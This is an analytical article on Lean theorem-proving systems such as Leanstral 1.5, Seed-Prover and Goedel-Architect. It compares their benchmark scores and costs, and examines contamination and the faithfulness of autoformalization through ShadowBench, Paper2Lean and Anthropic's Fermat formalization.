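The comparison is fair on cost, because $236 would pay for running Leanstral eight times on all of these tasks, but for running Opus on only about one in seven. On that budget, it doesn't matter that the cheaper model needs more tries, provided that the successful ones are easy to identify.

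The comparison is not a fair test of ability, because Opus would also improve with more attempts. Opus needs only 3.6 more points to match Leanstral's 43.2, and the first Leanstral gained 4.4 points from its second attempt, so a second attempt would probably be enough for Opus to catch up. However, two attempts by Opus would cost about $3,300, 14 times as much as Leanstral's eight.

In *GLM-5.3 vs. GLM 5.3 Flash on DeepSWE*, Together AI, which sells access to models, compared the large GLM-5.3 with the cheaper Flash on programming tasks, with 900 runs in total. Flash trailed by 5.6 points when each model had one attempt and by 2.6 points when each had four, at a seventeenth of the cost. The tasks were not in Lean, but strong models generally benefit from retries too, and I see no reason for Opus to be an exception.

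Eight attempts are also less useful when a task includes definitions, because Lean can identify a valid proof of a fixed statement but not the best definition. *AIProver* (2026), which translates research mathematics into Lean, therefore adds a separate judge that checks, among other things, whether the proof follows the original argument without new assumptions.

In the example about odd numbers, a user might receive eight files that all compile but contain three different definitions of "odd". FLTEval would count the task as solved if one of the eight was right. The user would still have to identify the right one, which can take expertise for the definitions in the Fermat project. A pass@8 score therefore overstates the practical benefit on such tasks, while a pass@1 score reflects what the user gets from a single run. The size of the effect depends on the share of FLTEval tasks that involve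 new definitions, which the posts don't give.

The choice of harness also adds some uncertainty. Mistral ran the Claude models in Vibe, the harness it recommends for Leanstral. Using one harness for every model makes the test more uniform, but some models may perform better in another. Opus 4.8, a later Claude model, did much better at algebra in the harness of Moalla and colleagues than in Anthropic's own, so Opus 4.6 might have scored quite differently on FLTEval in a different harness.

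Leanstral's 3.6-point lead over Opus is small, equal to five tasks if there are 139. A score near 40 has a standard error of about 4 points from the selection of tasks alone, so the result can't establish that eight attempts by Leanstral are better than one by Opus. It does show that they are about as good, at a much lower estimated cost. The 12-point gain over the first Leanstral would be 17 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

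### Newer models

Opus 4.6 is no longer a current model. SvelteBench, a web programming leaderboard, lists its successors Opus 4.7 and 4.8, along with Sonnet 5 and 5.5 and newer versions of all three Chinese models from the March comparison. SvelteBench scores can't show how the newer models would do on FLTEval, since Opus 4.6 and the four newer Claude models all score 100% there.

Mistral's two posts give no FLTEval scores for these newer models, and the model card for Leanstral 1.5 doesn't mention the benchmark. The July announcement says that 1.5 has widened its lead over open models three to ten times its size. This agrees with the March scores, since a single attempt by 1.5 beats four by Qwen3.5, but it doesn't cover the open models that came later. The closest recent evidence is from AutoformBench, where Cabannes found that frontier models largely struggled with the same tasks.

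Mistral open-sourced FLTEval with version 1.5, so anyone can run newer models on it and inspect its tasks and scoring rules. The risk of leaked answers has grown since then, because models trained from now on may also have seen the complete Lean proof that Anthropic released in September 2026 with *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

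## Scores on competition problems and graduate algebra

Mistral's other four benchmarks test theorem proving alone. In its July announcement, Mistral AI reports that Leanstral 1.5 solved every problem in miniF2F, 587 of 672 in PutnamBench, 87 of 100 in FATE-H and 34 of 100 in FATE-X. These were excellent results for a free model with 6.5 billion active parameters. On PutnamBench, Leanstral 1.5 and ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 worked on different sets of problems, so their scores don't support the narrow lead that Mistral claims.

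### From school competitions to doctoral exams

miniF2F is the easiest of the four. It has 488 problems, half for validation and half for the final test, and they range from elementary exercises to the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the hardest comes from the 1984 Olympiad. It concerns four odd whole numbers, 0 < a < b < c < d, with ad = bc, where a + d and b + c are both powers of two. The task is to show that a must be 1. The numbers 1, 3, 5 and 15 are an example, since 1 × 15 = 3 × 5 and the two sums are 16 and 8.

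In April 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% of this benchmark's test problems with 8,192 attempts at each, according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026). In June 2026, Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Goedel-Architect* that their system had solved 242 of the 244 test problems with one attempt each. It solved the other two, including the one from 1984, after another model supplied proofs in English. As far as they knew, no Lean prover had solved the whole test set before. Leanstral's perfect score came a few weeks later, when the benchmark was already too easy to rank strong provers. The announcement does not give the number of attempts.

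PutnamBench is much harder. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, with twelve problems worth ten points each. The median score is generally two points or less out of 120, according to Logical Intelligence, the company behind Aleph Prover. A problem from 1985 asks how few nonzero coefficients a polynomial can have if it is a product of the form (x − m₁)(x − m₂)…(x − m₅), where the five m's are different integers. The answer is three. The integers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 give x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x, and a short argument shows that two coefficients are not enough:

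- x⁵ alone has only the root 0.
- x⁵ + a has at most one integer root.
- x⁵ + ax = x(x⁴ + a) has at most three.
- In x⁵ + axᵏ with k of 2 or more, 0 is a repeated root, so the five roots can't all be different.

This argument takes a few lines on paper, but in Lean each case needs its own facts about degrees, coefficients and roots. Goedel-Architect failed to prove it as a single lemma, then succeeded after splitting it into cases.

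The FATE benchmarks cover abstract and commutative algebra, which study structures such as groups and rings. Nearly twenty postdocs and PhDs in algebra chose problems from textbooks, exams, research papers and online references, and five contributors to mathlib then translated 200 of them into Lean (Jiang, He and colleagues, *FATE*, 2025). FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours courses or graduate study, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond.

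A standard exam question in graduate algebra (not necessarily one in the benchmark) asks for a proof that no group with 132 elements is simple, meaning that every such group has a normal subgroup other than itself and the trivial one. If the group were simple, standard theorems would give it at least 120 elements of order 11 and 8 of order 3. That would leave only four elements, just enough for a single subgroup of size four, which would have to be normal because it is the only one of its size. The group therefore can't be simple. Most of the work in such a proof is choosing the right general theorems, and in Lean the prover also has to find them in mathlib.

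In 38% of FATE-X problems, the file first defines concepts that mathlib lacks, 2.4 on average, and the prover has to work out their basic properties itself. Jiang and colleagues also gave PhD students and postdocs in algebra five problems each, with two and a half hours to solve them in ordinary mathematical language. They solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of the FATE-X problems. Leanstral scored higher on both and had to write its proofs in Lean, but the people had only half an hour per problem on average.

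Scores on FATE rose quickly. In the original tests in 2025, the best models solved 3 of the FATE-H problems in 64 attempts each, and none solved any of FATE-X. Their reasoning in English was correct much more often than their Lean code. The most common faults were citing library theorems that don't exist and making mistakes in Lean itself. These models wrote each proof in one go. An agent can correct these faults by searching mathlib and reading Lean's error messages, which probably accounts for a good part of the later gains.

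### The systems Mistral compared

Mistral's announcement compares Leanstral with other provers that differ in much more than the underlying model.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that combines several models. One model writes a proof in English, and another turns it into a Lean sketch that derives the theorem from several lemmas, with `sorry` in place of their proofs. A third model, which can run Lean and Python and search mathlib, tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the second model revises the sketch. If it can do neither, the system repeats the process on that lemma, starting with a new proof in English, so it breaks hard problems into smaller and smaller pieces.

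The third model alone solved 359 of 660 Putnam problems, compared with 580 for the full system. It had eight runs of up to eight sessions, with up to 64,000 tokens per session, or about 4 million tokens per problem. At the nearest total budgets, Leanstral solved 244 problems with 1.6 million tokens and 493 with 8 million, so the two models seem about equally good alone. ByteDance reached 580 by adding the other two models and much more computation, while Mistral let one model work for longer.

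Goedel-Architect, which comes mainly from Princeton, first plans the whole proof as a "blueprint", a network of definitions and lemmas that leads to the theorem. It then tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel. After each round, it keeps the lemmas it has proved and revises the blueprint in response to the failures.

One Putnam problem from 1971, for example, is to prove that if nᶜ is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a nonnegative integer. The blueprint contained a lemma that every nondecreasing, integer-valued function f with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power function such as n² or n³. The prover found a counterexample, the function that is always 0, and the next blueprint excluded it by adding the condition f(1) = 1. The system disproved at least one of its own lemmas on 292 of the 672 problems.

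Chung and colleagues ran it on PutnamBench with DeepSeek V4 Flash. It solved 508 problems from the formal statements alone. With up to four attempts and a proof in English to guide the first blueprint, it solved 597. DeepSeek models wrote these English proofs in separate runs.

AxProverBase, the system from *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, ran Claude Opus 4.5 for up to 50 rounds. The model rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback and records lessons in short notes between rounds. It can also search mathlib and the web.

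Aleph Prover is the least transparent of the group because Logical Intelligence has not published a detailed description of how it works. The company gave it both the Lean statement and the original English version of each problem. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports an average of six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean per proof.

| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X | Attempts on PutnamBench | Proof in English as a guide | Cost per Putnam problem | Openness |
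|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 of 672 | 87 | 34 | 8 | none mentioned | about $4 | open weights |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 80 | 33 | one large search | yes, its own | $300 or more (Mistral's estimate) | closed |
| Goedel-Architect | 508 of 672 | – | – | 1, with 16 revisions | no | $0.44 | open weights and code |
| Goedel-Architect, guided | 597 of 672 | – | – | 4 | yes, from DeepSeek models | $1.47 | open weights and code |
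| AxProverBase | 54.7% | 66 | 24 | 1, with 50 rounds | no, but web search | $12.60 | open code, closed model |
| Aleph Prover, January 2026 | 668 of 672 | – | – | repeated with higher limits | not stated | $68 per solved problem | closed |

The table can't be used to rank models, because "one attempt" can mean anything from 50 complete rewrites to a search that runs for days. Moalla and colleagues instead compare the costs of the same model in different harnesses, or of different models in the same harness. None of the comparisons in Mistral's announcement holds the model or the harness fixed.

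### Seven problems ahead or four behind?

Leanstral solved 587 of 672 problems on PutnamBench, or 87.4%. ByteDance tested Seed-Prover 1.5 on 660 problems, from the competitions of 1962 to 2024, and it solved 580, or 87.9%. Mistral writes that Leanstral "edges out" Seed-Prover by 7 problems, but Seed-Prover solved a higher percentage.

PutnamBench has grown over time. *Seed-Prover* (2025), which describes the previous version of ByteDance's system, used 657 problems. The increase from 660 to 672 matches the twelve problems of the December 2025 competition, which are now in the benchmark. AxProverBase's score appears to be from the 660-problem set too, because 361 of 660 is 54.7%, and no whole number of problems out of 672 rounds to that percentage.

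ByteDance tested Seed-Prover 1.5 separately on the 2025 competition, where it solved 11 of the 12 problems. Adding that result brings its total to 591 of 672, four more than Leanstral. This total isn't perfectly fair either, because the system could use up to four times as much computation on those 12 problems as on the others.

Another way to compare the models is to remove the twelve 2025 problems from Leanstral's score, but the announcement gives no breakdown by year. Leanstral would lead Seed-Prover on the 660 shared problems only if it had solved six or fewer of the twelve. At its overall rate of 87%, it would be expected to solve ten or eleven of them, which would leave 576 or 577 of the older problems, compared with Seed-Prover's 580.

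Leanstral and Seed-Prover tied, which is impressive for Leanstral because Seed-Prover used much more computation. A gap of three or four problems in either direction means very little, and the maintainers have also corrected some of the statements over time.

The FATE scores are directly comparable because both companies used sets of 100 problems. Leanstral leads 34 to 33 on FATE-X and 87 to 80 on FATE-H. The one-problem lead on FATE-X could easily be due to chance. If each system had a 50% chance of solving just ten of the problems, and its other results stayed the same, the difference between their scores would typically vary by about two problems from run to run. By the same measure, the seven-problem lead on FATE-H is probably real, although Mistral's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts Leanstral had on either set.

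Mistral correctly claimed a new state of the art on FATE-X. Moalla and colleagues collected the best published results up to August 27, 2026, and Leanstral's score of 34 was still the highest. They then beat it with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved 43 problems in their harness with a limit of $14.35 per problem. Goedel-Architect was already using this model in June, so an open general-purpose model that could score higher existed before Leanstral 1.5, but nobody had yet published a run that showed this.

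### Four dollars against three hundred

Mistral gives the cost of Leanstral's PutnamBench run as about $4 per problem and estimates $300 or more for ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5. ByteDance did not publish a price, but it reported a budget of 10 H20-days per problem, or 240 hours on one Nvidia H20 GPU. In its announcement, Mistral does not state the GPU rental price it assumed, but $300 implies $1.25 per hour. At $2.50 per hour, the cost would be $600.

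The estimate could also be too high. ByteDance's chart of solution times shows that most of the problems its system solved took no more than a few hours, while the slowest took 53 hours. If the 10 days are an upper limit and the search stops when it finds a proof, the average problem used much less. The paper calls the figure a "compute budget" without saying whether it is a limit or an average.

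Leanstral's $4 raises more questions. The announcement does not say:

- whether it covers one attempt or all eight
- whether it is an average over all 672 problems or only the solved ones
- what price Mistral assumed for a token, or whether it used the cost of its own hardware
- whether text that the model had already processed counted at a lower rate

The cost comparison depends most on how many attempts the $4 covers. If a problem used the full 32 million tokens of its eight attempts for $4, a million tokens would cost 12.5 cents. Most problems would have needed far fewer tokens, provided that Mistral stopped after the first success. If $4 were the price of a single attempt, eight would cost $32, about a ninth of Mistral's estimate for Seed-Prover. Leanstral is therefore cheaper than Seed-Prover under any plausible reading, though the difference may be well below the 75-fold gap between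 the two published figures.

Goedel-Architect competes much more strongly on price. Its version with guidance in English solved ten more problems than Leanstral. Chung and colleagues put the total cost at $985.67, including failed attempts, or $1.47 per problem. Mistral left this result out of its main comparison because of the guidance.

That exclusion is hard to defend. Models wrote the English proofs as part of an automatic process, whereas official solutions would have removed much of the difficulty. Seed-Prover 1.5, which Mistral did include, also works from English proofs that it writes itself. One real difference is that Goedel-Architect's guided version can use the original English problem, while Seed-Prover starts from the Lean statement. A user with only a Lean statement would first have to explain it in English, but for most users that would be a small inconvenience, and they would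 get more proofs for less money.

The unguided version also costs less than Leanstral, at 44 cents per problem, but it solved 79 fewer problems. It made one attempt at each problem and Leanstral made eight, so the gap doesn't show which would solve more for the same money.

Mistral also compares its $4 with $54 to $68 for Aleph Prover. Logical Intelligence reported those average costs when Aleph had solved 637 problems in December 2025 and 668 in January 2026. In August, Aleph reached all 672, at an average of $73.98 and a total of $49,713.80. The most expensive proof cost $1,468.74.

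Comparing average costs per problem is misleading when the scores differ, because the last problems solved cost much more than the first. Going by the rounded averages, the 31 problems that Aleph added between December and January cost roughly $350 each, and the last four cost about $1,000 each. Leanstral didn't solve most of these problems, so its average doesn't include the cost of solving them. Aleph's first 500 problems, which cost $23 each, are a better comparison. Leanstral solved more than 500 problems at about a sixth of that price per problem, if its $4 average covers all eight attempts.

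### The records in late 2026

By October 2026, PutnamBench was essentially solved. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that EasyProver, a system built at Amazon Web Services around an unmodified Claude Fable 5, proved 669 of the 672 problems in a single run. The live leaderboard already showed a score of 100%.

In EasyProver, an agent that is stuck can start other agents, each with an empty context and its own copy of the project, and ask them to prove a lemma or try a different strategy. These agents report only their results, so the first agent doesn't have to read their failed attempts. It can act on an early result while the others are still working. The new agents can also start agents of their own, and some of the hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents.

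Ganguly and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5 with Lean but without this machinery, so they can't say how much the machinery contributed. Moalla and colleagues' results suggest that a strong model doesn't need it. Their much simpler harness solved every problem in the benchmark with GPT-5.5, at an estimated $17.86 each, about a quarter of Aleph's cost.

Progress on FATE-X was even larger. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same harness solved 90 of the 100 problems at $38 per problem, four months after Leanstral set its record of 34. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81 at $113 per problem. Moalla and colleagues did not test FATE-H, and none of the later papers discussed here reports a score above Leanstral's 87 on that benchmark.

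In July, Leanstral was a reasonable first choice for hard algebra problems in Lean, and the best published one. By November, a user with $40 to spend per problem could expect a general-purpose model to solve more than twice as many FATE-X-level problems as Leanstral. Leanstral's remaining advantages are that it is cheap and users can run it on their own hardware.

### Could the models have remembered the answers?

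A benchmark is contaminated if a model saw its problems or solutions during training. This is an obvious risk for the Putnam, whose problems and solutions have been in books and on websites for decades. The FATE problems also come from published sources, including widely used textbooks. As with FLTEval, Mistral's announcement mentions no precautions against contamination.

Contamination helps a model most when its training data included a Lean proof of the same statement, because the model can reproduce the whole proof. An English solution supplies only the idea, and the model still has to write the proof in Lean, which was the harder part for the models that Jiang and colleagues tested. Either kind of contamination makes the score a weaker measure of how the model would do on a new problem, though any proof that Lean's kernel accepts is still valid. AxProverBase didn't need to remember a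 solution, because it was allowed to search the web for proof strategies.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorisation by having a language model rewrite the miniF2F test problems. Some new versions were simpler or more general, and others reformulated the problem or asked for one step of its proof. Every prover tested scored lower on the rewritten problems than on the originals.

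This could be because the provers had partly memorised the originals, but there are other explanations. A more general theorem can be harder to prove, and a model that rewrites a theorem may produce a false one. When Leang and colleagues used the same method to make training data, they checked a sample of 2,000 statements with proofs written by their own model, and 12.2% failed. Some of those were probably true statements with bad proofs, but a few false statements in the altered benchmark would lower every prover's score even if none had memorised the originals.

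New competitions provide better evidence, and the results show that the best provers don't depend on having seen the solutions. ByteDance tested Seed-Prover 1.5 on the twelve Putnam problems from December 2025 when they were new, and the prover solved 11. Goedel-Architect solved 3 of the 6 problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after all its models had finished training. EasyProver solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moalla and colleagues' harness also solved all six, using GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released before the competition.

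Mistral reports no score for a competition held after Leanstral 1.5 was trained, and even the 2025 Putnam was more than six months old when the model came out. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad would be a good test, because it was held after the model's weights were released, and Lean versions of its six problems are public. Six problems are too few for a precise score, but solving several of them would rule out memorization as the main explanation for Leanstral's results.

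### What a solved benchmark can still measure

Once the best systems solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, their scores no longer show which is better. On miniF2F, Leanstral scored 100% and EasyProver missed one problem, for 99.6%, although EasyProver is far stronger than Leanstral on PutnamBench.

Such a benchmark can still measure efficiency, and Moalla and colleagues now use PutnamBench mainly to compare how many problems each system solves for a given amount of money. A tight budget can also make an easy benchmark hard again. *Lean Finder V2* (2026), which presents a search engine for mathlib, uses FATE-H to compare four search tools and a setup without any. In each setup, Claude Sonnet 5 gets the same prompt and at most $1 per problem. A run of 100 problems costs $90 to $98, so the agent uses most of its budget on nearly every problem, and a better search tool could make a difference.

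PutnamBench also remains difficult for small models that write a proof without feedback from Lean. Leang and colleagues' larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, solved 93 of the 672 problems. The benchmark is therefore still a useful measure of progress for teams training such models.

Comparing the strongest systems now requires harder or newer problems. Moalla and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol proved 14 of the 23 theorems in FormalQualBench, which are at the level of PhD qualifying exams. It also proved 78 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. Ganguly and colleagues generated thousands of new statements about computer programs, and EasyProver proved only 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, with half an hour for each. The Lean project's leaderboard, lean-eval, accepts new problems from the public, so its organisers can keep adding harder ones as provers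 improve. It checks solutions with Comparator.

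## Autoformalization: what the model does and what was measured

Mistral AI's model page describes Leanstral 1.5 as optimised for autoformalization, but the announcement gives no separate score for this task. Of the five benchmarks in the announcement, only FLTEval requires the model to write new definitions, and its score covers definitions and proofs together.

The reinforcement learning also seems to have rewarded only proofs, since both environments start from theorems already stated in Lean. Leanstral presumably learned to translate in the earlier stages of training.

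The remaining evidence comes from two demonstrations. In one, Mistral AI had Leanstral 1.5 infer from Rust code what each program was meant to do and state this as properties in Lean. The code seemed to violate 47 of these properties, but only 11 of them pointed to real bugs. Some of the other 36 may have misstated the programmer's intention. The other demonstration, from March, used the first Leanstral.

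### From Rocq to Lean

Mistral AI copied definitions written in Rocq, a proof assistant older than Lean, from a Princeton course page and asked Leanstral to convert them to Lean. The definitions describe a tiny programming language with assignments, conditionals and loops. Leanstral translated them and added the notation `c / st ⇒ st'`, which means that running program `c` from state `st` ends in state `st'`. A state records the value of every variable.

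The main definition, `ceval`, consists of seven rules for what running a program does. One rule says that if a loop's condition is true, its body takes `st` to `st'`, and running the loop again from `st'` ends in `st''`, then the whole loop takes `st` to `st''`.

A translator could easily write `st` instead of `st'` in the middle of this rule, so that the loop starts again from its original state. Lean would accept the rule, but proving that the loop finishes would require already having a proof that it finishes from the same state, so no loop whose condition is true at the start could ever finish. Every theorem of the form "if this loop finishes, then x is 0" would hold for such loops, whatever they did.

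Leanstral didn't make this mistake, and all seven of its rules are right. It also translated and proved a theorem about a program that adds 2 to the variable X, given the Rocq statement without its proof. The proof is limited evidence that the translation is correct, because the program is a single assignment and the proof uses only one of the seven rules. It would also have worked with a broken rule for loops.

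This translation was fairly easy because a formal source has no unstated assumptions or ambiguous words, and definitions of this kind look much the same in Rocq and Lean. The page is also from a widely used textbook, so Leanstral's training data may include Lean versions of it. Translating mathematics written in English is harder, and Mistral's posts include no example of it.

### A counter with one rule too many

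The model card for Leanstral 1.5 contains a sample answer that shows what can go wrong. The request asks for transition rules in the form of an inductive proposition, which is a definition that lists all the ways something can be true. It doesn't say what the rules should be about, so Leanstral made up a counter that "can only increment by 1 (no decrement, no shortcuts)". Without its comments, the definition reads:

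```lean
inductive ValidTransition : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | step1 : ∀ s, ValidTransition s (s + 1)
  | step2 : ∀ s, ValidTransition s (2 * s)
  | zero_step : ValidTransition 0 0
```

`ValidTransition a b` means the counter can go from a to b in one step. The first rule is the one in the description. The second is a shortcut that doubles the counter, so it can jump from 3 to 6. The third lets the counter stay at 0, which isn't an increment either and is redundant because doubling 0 already gives 0.

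Leanstral then tried to prove that every positive number is reachable from 0, and gave up partway through with the comment that the proof was messy. It offered a simpler model instead:

```lean
inductive CounterTrans : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | valid : ∀ n, CounterTrans n (n + 1)
```

This definition does match the description. The theorem that comes with it, `reach_positive`, doesn't. It states `∀ n > 0, CounterTrans 0 n`, and the answer calls the proof trivial. But `CounterTrans` describes a single step, so the theorem claims that one step leads from 0 to every positive number. That is true for 1 and false for 2, and a short Lean proof shows it:

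```lean
theorem not_reach_positive : ¬ ∀ n > 0, CounterTrans 0 n := by
  intro h
  have h2 : CounterTrans 0 2 := h 2 (by decide)
  cases h2
```

The last line makes Lean look for a rule that allows a step from 0 to 2. There is none, which contradicts the claim.

The answer confuses one step with any number of steps. To state what it meant, it needed a second definition:

```lean
inductive Reaches : Nat → Nat → Prop
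  | start {n : Nat} : Reaches n n
  | step {a b c : Nat} : Reaches a b → CounterTrans b c → Reaches a c

theorem reaches_all (n : Nat) : Reaches 0 n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => exact .start
  | succ n ih => exact .step ih (.valid n)
```

The proof by induction is now trivial. The counter reaches 0 in zero steps, and if it reaches n, one more step takes it to n + 1.

The sample request gave Leanstral no tools, so the model wrote its answer without checking it in Lean. The card's next example offers a tool for running Lean code. A check would have caught some of the problems. Lean would have rejected the abandoned proof, and an agent trying to prove `reach_positive` would have failed and might have found the counterexample.

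Lean would have accepted the doubling rule, though, and even the corrected theorem would not expose it. If `Reaches` used `ValidTransition`, the counter could still get from 0 to every number one step at a time, so nearly the same proof would be valid even though it described the wrong counter.

A better test is a theorem that should follow from the description, such as the claim that every step adds exactly 1. This claim holds for `CounterTrans` but fails for `ValidTransition`, which allows a step from 3 to 6. Writing a few small theorems like this is an easy way to check a definition from Leanstral or any other model.

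Mistral included the sample to show programmers how to send a request. Estimating how often Leanstral makes such mistakes requires a benchmark rather than a single example.

### Why compiling is a poor score

The compiler rejects badly formed statements, such as one that adds a number to a set, but it accepts well-formed statements that don't mean the same thing as the original. A comparison with a reference answer can reject a correct translation that is written differently. Experts can judge each translation, but they are slow and expensive.

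*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested many systems on 227 university-level statements and judged faithfulness by the same standard for all of them. Every system produced more statements that compiled than statements that were faithful, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The gap was largest for the paper's own tool-using agent, which got 87.2% of the statements to compile but formalized only 57.7% faithfully.

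### ShadowBench: testing a theorem by its consequences

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of small test theorems into an automatic score. Each of its 178 problems gives a theorem and its proof in ordinary language, and the system has to write both in Lean. The problems range from postgraduate to research level and cover eight areas of mathematics.

For each problem, mathematicians start from a correct Lean statement T and prepare "shadows", which are smaller theorems that follow from T and together imply it. Suppose T says that if n is even, then n² is even and n + 1 is odd. One shadow could be that n² is even if n is, and the other that n + 1 is odd if n is even. A submitted theorem T̂ passes if it compiles, with its proof, and meets two conditions:

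```
forward:   T̂ ⇒ S₁,  T̂ ⇒ S₂,  …,  T̂ ⇒ Sₙ
backward:  S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ⇒ T̂
```

A submission that covers only n² is too weak and fails the forward check for the second shadow. One that adds an extra conclusion passes the forward checks but fails the backward check. Since the shadows together are equivalent to T, a submission that passes every check is also equivalent to T, even if it is worded differently.

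In logic, any true statement implies any other true statement. If any proof were allowed, the shadows could be proved from scratch and the test would be worthless. The checks therefore have to use the submission itself. In the forward direction, a short prepared proof must derive each shadow from the submitted theorem, and in the backward direction, the proof may use only the shadows.

The language model Qwen3-235B drafted the shadows and the checks. Lean confirmed that the first draft was complete for 85% of the problems, and experts guided the model through the rest. Preparing the checks took about 10 minutes per problem, and the same checks can then grade any number of submissions.

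The scores were very low. Han and colleagues tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with and without Numina-Lean-Agent, a harness that adds search and compilation tools. The last column is calculated from the reported results.

| System | Compiled | Passed | Share of compiled outputs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Numina | 61.8% | 11.2% | 18% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 20.2% | 2.8% | 14% |
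| Codex with GPT-5.4 and Numina | 55.6% | 10.1% | 18% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 16.9% | 2.2% | 13% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the extra tools do more to help systems write Lean that compiles than to help them express the right mathematics. This is true in percentage points, but the share of compiled outputs that were faithful did not fall when the agents had the tools. It was rather low either way, and if anything rose slightly with them.

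One bad submission concerned Brahmagupta's formula, which gives the area of a four-sided figure whose corners lie on a circle. If the sides are a, b, c and d, and s is half their sum, the area is √((s−a)(s−b)(s−c)(s−d)). Claude Code introduced K as a number and assumed it equals a sum of two sine terms, which comes from cutting the figure into two triangles, instead of defining K as the area. The theorem it proved is a correct identity about K, but the statement does not refer to the area of any figure.

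### Do the checks agree with mathematicians?

Two mathematicians independently judged the compiled outputs from six of the setups and discussed their disagreements. The reported rates imply that they accepted 43 of 242. The shadow test accepted 40 of those 43 and none of the others, so it agreed with the experts 98.8% of the time. The three it missed used different names for their supporting definitions, so the checks could not connect to them.

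Agreement with the experts makes a test look better than it is here, because a test that rejected every output would agree with them 82% of the time. The shadow test is still clearly good, since it made only three mistakes. A panel of language models agreed with the experts 78.5% of the time, which is worse than rejecting everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each voted three times on every output, and the majority accepted about 17, of which the experts accepted only 4.

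The experts did not judge the outputs of Opus 4.8, the best system, so its 11.2% score comes from the shadow test alone. This probably makes little difference, because the experts also accepted only 18% of the compiled outputs they judged.

The gap between the share of translations that compile and the share that are faithful depends a lot on the problems. When Han and colleagues applied their method to ProofNet, whose undergraduate exercises mostly have a single short conclusion, the gap averaged only 2.1 points across 16 models. ShadowBench's reference solutions contain an average of 4.5 supporting definitions and lemmas, while ProofNet's contain none. Faithful translation is therefore much closer to solved for textbook exercises than for theorems that need new definitions, the kind Mistral built Leanstral to work on.

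Han and colleagues tested three pairs of older, smaller models that specialise in Lean, but did not test Leanstral. In each pair, one model translated and the other proved, and all three pairs scored zero. These models wrote their answers without feedback from Lean, so the result is weak evidence about an agent like Leanstral.

### Paper2Lean: twenty whole papers

The results are much better when a system has a narrow subject, a good library and a lot of computation. *PAPER2LEAN* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) translated 20 research papers on mathematical optimization into Lean, including all the proofs. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra.

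The system first extracts the definitions and theorems from a paper and maps which ones depend on which. One agent translates each item, another compares the translation with the source, and a third repairs it if they differ. This repeats until the second agent accepts the translation. Other agents then plan and write the proofs. They could use mathlib and a prewritten 48,005-line library of standard results in the field.

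All 20 projects compiled without `sorry`. Four experts, two per paper, then compared the Lean statements with the papers and judged 473 items faithful. Bai and colleagues give the total as 494, for a rate of 95.7%, but their figures for the individual papers add up to 497, which makes the rate 95.2%. They probably used the number of Lean files as the total by mistake. Thirteen papers had no unfaithful items, and the worst had 6 out of 24.

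One translation error produced a theorem that is proved but trivial. According to a remark in one of the papers, if a function has a certain property, the path of a system converges in a strong sense. The Lean version instead assumes the property and concludes the same property, so its proof is just `id`, the function that returns its input. Lean accepted the proof because it is valid, but the agent that compares translations with the source wrongly approved the translation.

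Another error probably came from the effort to finish a proof. If the agents fail repeatedly and decide that an assumption is missing, the system lets them add it to the theorem. The addition can be correct. One paper's proof used, "by hypothesis", a condition that its theorem never listed, and the experts accepted the Lean version that added it. But in another case, the Lean theorem assumed that a velocity tends to zero, which the paper proves, so the Lean theorem was weaker than the original.

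Leanstral's users face the same risk when they let it edit statements as well as proofs. SafeVerify can't prevent this in autoformalization, because there is no original Lean statement to compare with.

Bai and colleagues' system got about 95% right, while the best system on ShadowBench passed only 11%. Part of the gap is that ShadowBench counts an unfinished proof as a failure, but even among finished proofs only 18% were faithful. Bai and colleagues also checked every translation before proving it, worked in one field, prepared a library for it, and used about 111 million tokens per paper. Their experts judged each statement in the context of the whole paper, which can be more forgiving than a fixed test. The tasks differ so much that the two figures don't contradict each other.

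Bai and colleagues did not test Leanstral either. They compared GPT-5.6-Terra with only one other model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on three of the papers. Each model translated 80 of 81 statements correctly, but DeepSeek used 3.4 times as many tokens on the proofs. GPT-5.6-Terra used about a fifth of its tokens to translate and check the statements, and the rest on the proofs. If Leanstral can translate about as well as these models, a similar system could use it for both translation and proof, but nobody has published such a test.

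### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The largest autoformalization so far is Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, released in September 2026. Dozens of copies of an internal Claude model, which Anthropic compares to Claude Fable 5.1, worked in parallel from August 7 to 17 and wrote about six billion tokens. Leanstral's longest published run, the proof about AVL trees, took 2.7 million tokens, so Anthropic's project was more than 2,000 times as large.

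The result has 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, which is several times the size of mathlib. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the final theorem depends on 29,511 others, and the proof files contain about 533,000 supporting lemmas. That is roughly 200,000 tokens for each of the 29,511 theorems, about what a single Leanstral session can hold before it has to summarise.

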